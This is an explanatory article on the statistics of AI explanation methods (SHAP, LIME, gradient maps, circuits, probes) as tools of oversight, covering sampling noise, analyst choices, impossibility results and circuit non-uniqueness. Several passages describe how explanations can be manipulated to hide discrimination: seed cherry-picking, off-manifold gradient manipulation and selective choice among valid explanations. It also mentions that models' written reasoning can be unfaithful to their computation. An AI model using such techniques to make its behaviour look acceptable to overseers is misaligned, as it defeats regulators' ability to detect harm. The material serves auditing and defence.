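# Statistical uncertainty and manipulation in explanations used to oversee AI

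## What an explanation measures and what can make it wrong

An explanation of an AI system is any output that someone offers as an account of why the system behaved as it did. It may be a list of the inputs that most influenced a decision, a diagram of the internal parts that produced the behaviour, or a paragraph in which a language model describes its own reasoning. Developers, auditors and regulators use explanations because nobody can understand a large neural network's behaviour by reading its millions or billions of numerical weights. For example, a bank might send its regulator a chart in which income accounts for most of a lending model's decision and postcode for almost none, and offer it as proof that the model does not discriminate by neighbourhood. The regulator would then need to know what could justify relying on the chart.

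The main argument for asking for explanations is that test scores can mislead. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words that drove it, though these have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection, so its 94% accuracy did not show how well it would classify posts from elsewhere.

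Ribeiro and colleagues found a fault, and anyone can confirm it by deleting the word "Posting" and seeing whether the prediction changes. The regulator with the lending chart has to make a harder inference, because the bank is offering the chart as evidence that its model does not depend on postcode. The chart supports that claim only if the method would have given postcode a large number had the model depended on it, if another competent analyst would have drawn a similar chart, and if the bank did nothing to make postcode look unimportant.

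### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution, such as the lending chart, gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction. Well-known attribution methods include LIME, gradient maps and SHAP, which the next part works through.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes altered copies of the input, with some words deleted or some patches of an image greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum with only a few terms to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. They describe the model near this one input, so a feature's coefficient may be small even if the feature matters across the whole population, or large even if it doesn't.

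Gradient maps, also called saliency maps, are older. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used them to visualise image classifiers. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes how to make one by computing the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel. The brightest pixels on the map are those where a small change would most change the score. The raw maps tend to be noisy. A variant, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network instead and produces a coarser heatmap.

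Other explanations describe the inside of the model. A circuit is a small part of a neural network's internal connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They commonly check this by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how much the network's output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into features that can be read separately. An explanation based on one might be that a feature labelled "deception" stayed inactive throughout a test.

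An internal readout is a score or text derived from a model's internal activity rather than its output. The usual example is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from that activity, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explanation methods, notes that probes detect what a network encodes, which may differ from what it uses.

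The last kind of explanation is the model's own written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. It is the easiest kind to read and obtain, but it is also an output of the system under examination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which this reasoning was often unfaithful to the underlying computation. Many plausible explanations can fit the same behaviour after the fact.

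### The Shapley value

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a calculation from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper proposed a way to divide a team's joint earnings when the members' contributions depend on one another. Under his rule, members join one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the total when they join, averaged over every possible order. Several researchers had already applied the rule to predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the method its current form and name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the features are the team members, and the total is the model's expected output given the features revealed so far.

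Write $N$ for the set of all features, $d$ for their number, and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

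Take a loan model with two inputs whose output is a probability of approval. With no features known, the average output is 0.30. For one applicant, income alone moves it to 0.50, postcode alone moves it to 0.40, and both together move it to 0.70. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
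| Postcode, then income | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

On their own, income is worth 0.20 and postcode 0.10. Knowing both adds another 0.10, which the Shapley rule splits equally, so income receives 0.25 and postcode 0.15. These sum to the 0.40 difference between 0.70 and 0.30. The model does not determine how the interaction is split, and a regulator worried about postcodes might reasonably assign all of it to postcode, raising postcode's share to 0.20.

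Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley rule has all three of the following properties. The attributions and the starting average add up to the output. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. Attributions can add up to the output and still be wrong. Each order of arrival in the table sums to 0.40, so software that tried only one order would report 0.20 and 0.20, which are the wrong attributions but have the correct total.

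The theorem also leaves open what $v$ is. A model cannot run without a postcode, so the analyst has to decide what "postcode unknown" means. The interventional definition fills in postcodes from other applicants, whatever their income. The conditional definition uses only applicants who share the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, that this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The two definitions agree in general only when the features are independent, and income and postcode rarely are.

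In an extreme case, a second lender's model ignores postcode and outputs 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else. Half the applicants are high earners, and they all live in one postcode where nobody else lives. For a high earner, the output is 1 and the average is 0.5, leaving 0.5 to share between the features. Under the interventional definition, changing postcode alone has no effect, so income receives 0.5 and postcode receives 0. Under the conditional definition, postcode reveals income, so each feature receives 0.25. The 0 means that a different postcode would not have changed the output, and the 0.25 means that postcode carries information about the output. A regulator investigating discrimination by neighbourhood might find either number useful, and a bar labelled "SHAP" could show either one.

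Specialists disagree about which definition to use by default. According to Sarpong and Commey, some recommend the interventional definition for almost all purposes because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Others, writing about risk management, object that the interventional definition requires running the model on combinations of features that never occur in real data.

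The formula is also hard to compute in practice because it runs over every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Some kinds of model, such as decision trees, allow an exact shortcut. For most others, the software averages the results from a random sample of orders or subsets, so the bar on the bank's chart is an estimate.

### Estimates, and what "95%" promises

In statistical terms, the estimand is the exact quantity that an explanation is supposed to measure, the estimator is the procedure that turns limited data into a number, and the estimate is that number. For the lending chart, the estimand is an average over all orders of arrival under one stated meaning of "unknown", and the estimator is the sampling software. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for treating circuits, probes and other explanations as estimates of a quantity that their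 users should be able to name.

Naming the quantity an explanation measures is important because a flawless calculation can still measure the wrong thing. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened out by then. A gradient map at that point would mark the feature as nearly irrelevant, even though the computation contains no error. The slope correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, but an overseer who wants to know whether the input mattered needs a different measure. Researchers can make the same mistake with probes. A researcher who can read a concept off a network's activity may report that the network computes with that concept, which is a further claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*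 calls this an estimand/claim mismatch.

Once the estimand is clear, analysts usually express uncertainty about the estimate with a confidence interval, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1930s. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) restate his definition in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of producing an interval that contains the true value, whatever that value is. Analysts can also compute such intervals for attributions.

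Suppose the bank's chart gives the postcode attribution as 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.03. The 95% describes how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value, and it was fixed before anyone saw the data. It doesn't follow that the true value lies between 0.01 and 0.03 with 95% probability. Morey and colleagues show this with a deliberately artificial procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval containing every number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The interval contains the true average half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average.

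The interval is also a poor forecast of the next audit's estimate. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) calculate that a second study of the same quantity, with the same precision and no bias, gives an estimate inside the first study's 95% interval 83% of the time. A regulator who repeats the bank's analysis will therefore land outside the bank's interval about one time in six, even when everybody is honest and competent.

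Training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In the best-known study of intervals, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. That figure probably overstates how often people misunderstand intervals, because one of the statements ("we can be 95% confident that the true mean lies between...") is close to wording that proponents of intervals use, and later researchers criticised the questionnaire. But in broader tests of medical residents and nursing faculty in the United States, only about 12% to 46% answered questions about intervals correctly.

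The 95% guarantee applies over the long run, so it is more useful to an oversight body than to someone with a single case. A regulator who receives 200 valid 95% intervals in a year should expect about ten to miss the true value. The same arithmetic applies within a single chart. If a model has 40 features and each attribution has its own 95% interval, about two of those intervals will miss on average, and nobody can tell from the chart which ones.

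### Three sources of error

The discussion so far has assumed that the confidence intervals are valid. Greenland and colleagues warn that a confidence interval gives only "a best-case measure" of uncertainty, because it depends on a statistical model that may be wrong. For explanations of AI systems, the real uncertainty can be much larger than this best case, and it helps to consider sampling noise, the analyst's choices and deliberate manipulation separately.

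Sampling noise arises because an analysis uses a limited number of draws, such as the orders of arrival the SHAP software tried, the applicants it borrowed postcodes from, or the altered copies LIME generated. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because copies far from the original get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts sampling among several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Taking more draws reduces the noise. When SHAP software draws orders at random, using four times as many halves the typical error.

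Before drawing any random samples, an analyst chooses a method, a dataset, a reference point and a set of thresholds. One complete set of such choices is a specification. Sarpong and Commey show how much a single choice can change an explanation, using a model that multiplies its two inputs, examined at the point (1, 1). They apply integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. If the path starts at (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, but if it starts at (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and there is no randomness to average away. Neither answer is a mistake, since they compare the prediction with different starting points. In the survey's words, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". People who study a model's internals make similar choices,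 such as how to disable a component or how flexible to make a probe.

Manipulation occurs when the party under examination shapes the result. A developer can alter the model so that its explanations look innocent while its decisions stay the same, or supply inputs chosen to have the same effect. Presenting an explanation that makes an unfair system look fair is usually called fairwashing, and it does not require much technical skill. For example, a bank could run an honest analysis 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random draws, and submit the run with the lowest interval for postcode's influence. Any one valid 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below the true value, but the lowest of 20 independent ones has about a 40% chance ($1 - 0.975^{20}$). Each run is sound, but choosing among them after seeing the results is manipulation. If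 the analyst had fixed the seed in advance, it would have contributed only ordinary sampling noise.

Greenland and colleagues say that such selective reporting destroys even the limited meaning an interval has under ideal conditions. They also note that selection can favour small or null results as well as striking ones. Some studies have found smaller estimates and more "nonsignificant" results in publications whose funders had a stake in there being no effect. A bank that wants its postcode attribution to be zero has the same incentive to report selectively.

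An ordinary confidence interval covers only the sampling noise, and a little algebra shows why. Let $\theta^*$ be the quantity that bears on the regulator's question, let $\theta_s$ be the estimand under the specification $s$ that the analyst used, and let $\hat\theta_s$ be the estimate. Then

$$\hat\theta_s - \theta^* = (\hat\theta_s - \theta_s) + (\theta_s - \theta^*)$$

The width of the usual interval reflects only how much $\hat\theta_s - \theta_s$ would vary across repeated draws with the specification held fixed. The gap $\theta_s - \theta^*$ is the same for every draw, so it does not affect the width.

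More data can then make a confidence interval less likely to contain $\theta^*$. Suppose the specification is off by 0.05 and the standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise, is also 0.05. With normally distributed noise, a nominal 95% interval contains $\theta^*$ about 83% of the time. With sixteen times as many draws, the standard error falls to 0.0125 and the interval narrows around the wrong number. It would look much more impressive to a regulator, but it would contain $\theta^*$ only about 2% of the time.

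An analyst can partly estimate the gap by running many reasonable specifications and reporting how far the answers spread, but this is less help against manipulation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the manipulability of attributions as a symptom of questions that the available evidence does not settle. If the evidence fixed the attribution, nobody could change the attribution without changing the evidence. This seems mathematically right, but an overseer also has to consider who is making the choices. An honest analyst who picks a somewhat arbitrary reference point may err in either direction, and a spread of specifications gives some idea of how much. A developer with a licence at stake will err in its own favour, and can change the model or the submission after learning which method the regulator intends to use. The method's error rate in earlier, honest trials is then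 no longer a safe guide.

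## Mathematical limits on what explanations can establish

When the evidence fits several explanations that contradict one another, neither collecting more data nor comparing specifications can settle which is right. Theorists have proved that this can happen with feature attributions, and researchers have counted cases in circuits. These results rest on assumptions, and an overseer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a narrower question or running a different test.

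### Models that differ only outside the data

Suppose a lender's records list each applicant's salary in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ give every applicant the same score, so no test on real records can distinguish them, yet they receive opposite attributions. A gradient map assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ for $f$, and the reverse for $g$. Interventional SHAP also assigns all the attribution to $x_1$ for $f$ and to $x_2$ for $g$.

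Infinitely many other models give the same scores. For any $c$, the model $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$ matches $f$ on every record, because the term in brackets is zero on every record. Its gradient attributions are $1 + c$ for $x_1$ and $-c$ for $x_2$, so with $c = 99$ they are 100 and −99.

These attributions are all correct. The models are different functions and would disagree about an applicant whose two columns differed. But the data contains no such applicant, so the attributions describe how each model would treat people the lender has never seen. Interventional SHAP uses made-up records of this kind to compute its values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which the method can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Users don't seem to mind impossible records. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the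 highest rating for clarity to a variant of SHAP that fills in every missing feature independently, which makes such records even more common.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) develop this into a general geometric argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that real data vary in far fewer independent ways than there are input variables. An image of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static, so the real images occupy a thin surface inside a much larger space. Training determines a classifier's slope along that surface but leaves its slope in directions off the surface unconstrained. Because far more directions lead off the surface than along it, a gradient map consists mostly of slopes that the data never determined.

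For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient explanation close to the target. If the data vary in $d$ directions and there are $D$ input features, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$, with slopes rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For data that vary in 20 directions among 1,000 input features, the difference is at most 0.02.

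Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank whose model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. A gradient explanation would expose the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, so gender looks negligible in a chart of the weights.

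The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, not that an honestly trained model has a misleading explanation. However, Anders and colleagues note that training leaves the slopes in directions off the surface more or less random, which adds noise to honest explanations too.

Their remedy is to estimate the surface and remove the part of the gradient that points away from it. If the estimate is right, the original and the manipulated classifier receive the same explanation. Estimating the surface for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. In the two-column example, this method gives each column half the credit for both $f$ and $g$. SHAP under the conditional definition also splits the credit equally, because it evaluates $f$ and $g$ only on inputs consistent with the data.

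The drawback is that the regulator can no longer tell which column the model uses. *Shapley Sets* (2023) warns that conditional attributions can lead people to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tests a compromise that uses only records in or near the region of real data. For the model $f = x_1$ with a correlated feature $x_2$, the compromise gave much the same answers as the conditional definition when the correlation reached 0.99.

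Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right definition depends on the application. In oversight, if a method gives $f$ and $g$ the same attributions, a developer gains nothing by swapping one for the other, but a regulator can't use the method to find out which one the developer built. The regulator could instead run the model on a made-up record with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, for which $f$ would output 1 and $g$ would output 0.

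### When an attribution is no better than a guess

The two-column example depends on features that move together. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result that also covers independent features and applies to every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property from Lundberg and Lee's theorem, with the starting average computed over a baseline, which may be a population or a single reference input. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

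Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether such attributions show how the output would change if one feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same. A rejected applicant needs this information to decide whether raising a figure in the application would help, and an auditor needs it to check whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore.

When a model uses a single feature, completeness alone determines that feature's attribution, which is the model's output minus its average output. The table shows three lending models that use only income, with equal numbers of applicants at each of five income levels (in thousands). The attribution is for an applicant whose income is 50.

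| Model | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Income has an attribution of 0.2 in both models A and B, although a small raise would help this applicant under A and hurt them under B. Income has an attribution of zero in model C, although C behaves identically to A for incomes between 40 and 60. The attribution depends on how the model treats people who earn 20 or 80, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

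The general theorem concerns any rule that takes an attribution and decides whether the model has some behaviour. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model with the behaviour, and its specificity is the probability that it clears a model without it, each taken for the least favourable model. For complete and linear methods,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

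Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so the coin does as well as the best possible rule.

This matters to anyone who reads a small attribution as evidence that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The bank with the lending chart makes the same inference about postcode.

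The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the small range in question, which it nearly always does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with different behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, and most attribution methods recover that slope correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients, because they are not complete, and for sufficiently small changes they give a perfect answer to the question.

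The theorem describes the worst case, but results from Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this case is fairly typical when attributions are used to infer how a model responds to small input changes. They proved that, under mild conditions, attributions for the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, have the wrong sign at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared attributions with the networks' actual responses to small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

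Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two popular properties do not make an attribution informative about local behaviour. Later authors sometimes overstate this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Their own recommendation is to define the question precisely and then query the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, an examiner can try $n$ random values of that feature within a range of width $\delta$ and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit, and the examiner cares about changes of at least $\varepsilon$, this test never raises a false alarm and has

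$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries detect a dependence 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 queries for 90% sensitivity. The guarantee also depends on $L$, which the examiner may have to take on trust. If the true value of $L$ is 10 rather than 1, the same five queries guarantee a sensitivity of only about 18%.

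### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can also look inside the network by disabling a component and observing the effect. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such evidence leads to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and check each one.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and accept either. An explanation has to specify which steps the network carries out and which neurons carry them out.

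Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, consistently with their activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different steps to the network or place the same steps in different neurons.

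Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

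Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that the problem might not carry over to large models. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, has since examined three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as "Who is the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King*?", which requires identifying Simba and then his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values recorded while the model answered the easier question of who the main character is. This usually switched the model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba".

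Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. Among the questions where all twelve together switched the model's answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was less common when the model was confident of its original answer (4 of 13 cases) than when it was less confident (13 of 15), though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. These are groups of neurons rather than full circuits, but they show that the ambiguity also occurs outside toy networks.

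Researchers who report a circuit often don't say whether others exist. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims about networks, gives the example of a well-known study that located a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small without stating whether the circuit covered every causal pathway. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures the problems this ambiguity causes when a company files an explanation with a regulator.

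### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a framework that covers both attributions and circuits. It defines an interpretability task by three choices. There is a distribution $\mu$ of queries about the system, such as "what would the output be if this neuron were switched off?" There is a set of admissible explanations, such as all possible circuits. And there is an error measure $D$, which scores the difference between the system's true answer $a(q)$ to a query $q$ and the answer $S_e(q)$ that explanation $e$ implies. The error of an explanation is its average over queries:

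$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(a(q),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

The best explanation is the one with the smallest error. The framework distinguishes four ways in which this can go wrong:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The analyst has too few queries or inputs to measure $L$ accurately | More data, and corrections for testing many things at once |
| Misspecification | Even the best admissible explanation has a large error | A wider set of explanations |
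| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations share the smallest error | Queries that separate them, or a narrower set of explanations |
| Estimand/claim mismatch | $L$ measures something other than what the claim is about | Measuring what the claim is about, and comparison with null models |

More data reduces estimation error by bringing each explanation's measured error closer to its true error. If two explanations have the same true error, more data only makes it clearer that their errors are equal.

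*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a system that has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Each possible explanation is one of four candidate circuits, and any part a circuit leaves out is treated as always 0. The table gives each circuit's error when the input is 1 half the time.

| Candidate circuit | No intervention | Force A to 1 | Force B to 1 |
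|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits ("A only", "B only" and both parts together) reproduce the normal output perfectly, so an analyst who checks only that output cannot choose between them, however many inputs they test. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between "A only" and "B only", which no general rule can break because the two parts are interchangeable. Forcing each part to 1 in turn distinguishes the circuits, because only the one with both parts predicts the results. If the analyst cannot make these interventions, they should report all three circuits.

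Richer interventions can also overturn a conclusion that looked secure. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But almost nothing changed when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

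*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes incomplete explanations as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier. The example with A and B partly supports that view, because a better experiment resolved the ambiguity. But that experiment's designers knew in advance which parts to force. In a large network, backup pathways may activate only in certain contexts, and nobody yet knows how to find a set of interventions that exposes them all.

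Restricting which explanations are admissible can also produce a unique answer, but that answer may reflect the restriction. For example, a developer who considers only two candidate circuits will more easily settle on one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such restrictions as long as the analyst reports them as assumptions.

A regulator may not need a unique explanation. In the example, three circuits fit the normal outputs, but disabling A alone leaves those outputs unchanged whichever circuit is chosen as the explanation. The effect of a specified intervention has one correct value, even when there is no single correct answer to whether the mechanism is located in A. An overseer can therefore rely on a narrow claim supported by every explanation that fits the data, and should distrust a claim supported by only some of them.

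Some researchers judge explanations only by their usefulness. On this pragmatic view, having 85 perfect circuits is no problem if an engineer can use any of them to predict or change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues take the view seriously and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. The comparison is less reassuring for networks, because those formulations agree in every situation, while two circuits that match on the tested inputs may diverge on new ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism but argues that measures of usefulness must also have null models and error estimates. For a regulator, a useful explanation helps distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, and whether it does so depends partly on who produced it.

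### When the provider and the recipient want different things

An engineer choosing among 85 valid circuits has no reason to pick a misleading one, but a company under investigation might. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that researchers developed most explanation methods for cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative answer. Lawmakers mostly want explanations for disputes, such as one between a bank and an applicant it has turned down, where the bank has an interest in explanations that nobody can contest.

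Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let the bank influence an explanation without doing anything improper: the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Models that perform equally well can have different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from everyone to the person's own group moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

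Explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been 10,000 euros higher" give the bank even more discretion. For a typical model trained on a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different such explanations for each applicant. All of them are true, and the bank can choose which one to send.

Access to the source code would let an examiner catch a faulty or rigged implementation, but it would not show which of several reasonable explanations is correct. Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that the examiner should test the system directly. Even checking that an explanation has anything to do with the system requires querying it, and they write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless," because the examiner can then measure discrimination without the bank's explanation.

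That conclusion seems right for explanations that the bank selects, but too strong as a general rule. An examiner can also produce explanations and use them to decide what to test. For example, few people would have thought to test Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier by deleting the word "Posting" until an explanation highlighted it. Direct testing can also quickly require too many queries, as the figure of 20,000 for ten features suggests, and a language model accepts far more varied inputs than a lending model. Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of single decisions based on tabular data, and say more research is needed on what an examiner can learn from queries alone.

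They also consider requiring models simple enough for people to understand directly. They expect these to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. Anders and colleagues' bank example gives some reason for caution. The bank's model was a logistic regression, which converted a weighted sum of three inputs into a probability. Few models are easier to read, but the chart of its weights was still misleading. A regulator with the full formula could discover that the income and tax terms almost cancel, but would have to know that taxes are always 0.4 times income.

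## How much feature attributions vary when the measurement is repeated

A bank and its regulator could agree on an attribution method, what "unknown" means and whom to compare an applicant with, and still report different numbers, because each would estimate the attribution from a random sample. An interval can describe this variation, and an analyst can often work out in advance how much computing a given precision will take. Attributions also change when the bank retrains its model, the analyst switches methods, or someone corrects a typing error in the input, but most published intervals don't include these changes.

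### From random draws to an interval

For one applicant to the two-feature loan model, postcode had a Shapley value of 0.15. Under the interventional definition, software can estimate that value by repeating the following steps:

1. Put income and postcode in a random order.
2. Pick a random person from the background population, which is the group that serves as the comparison.
3. Take that person's record, overwrite every feature that comes before postcode in the order with the applicant's own values, and run the model.
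4. Overwrite the postcode as well, and run the model again.
5. Record the change in the output.

The estimate $\hat\phi$ is the average change over $n$ draws. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and for large $n$ an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 200 draws the standard error is about 0.021, so postcode's attribution is 0.15 ± 0.042. To plan for a half-width of $h$, the analyst solves the same formula for $n$:

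$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{h}\right)^2$$

A half-width of 0.01 requires about 3,460 draws, or 6,920 runs of the model. That takes very little compute for a lending model but could take a lot for a large language model.

Most of the noise in this example comes from the background records. Postcode adds 0.20 on average in one order and 0.10 in the other, so the choice of order accounts for a standard deviation of only 0.05 of the total 0.30. Analysts often give SHAP software a fixed background sample, say 100 records, and reuse it for every calculation. Trying more orders doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 100 records were picked. In the loan example, that error alone could be as large as ±0.058. An analyst who computed both orders exactly on the same 100 records would get an identical answer every time and might conclude that there was no uncertainty.

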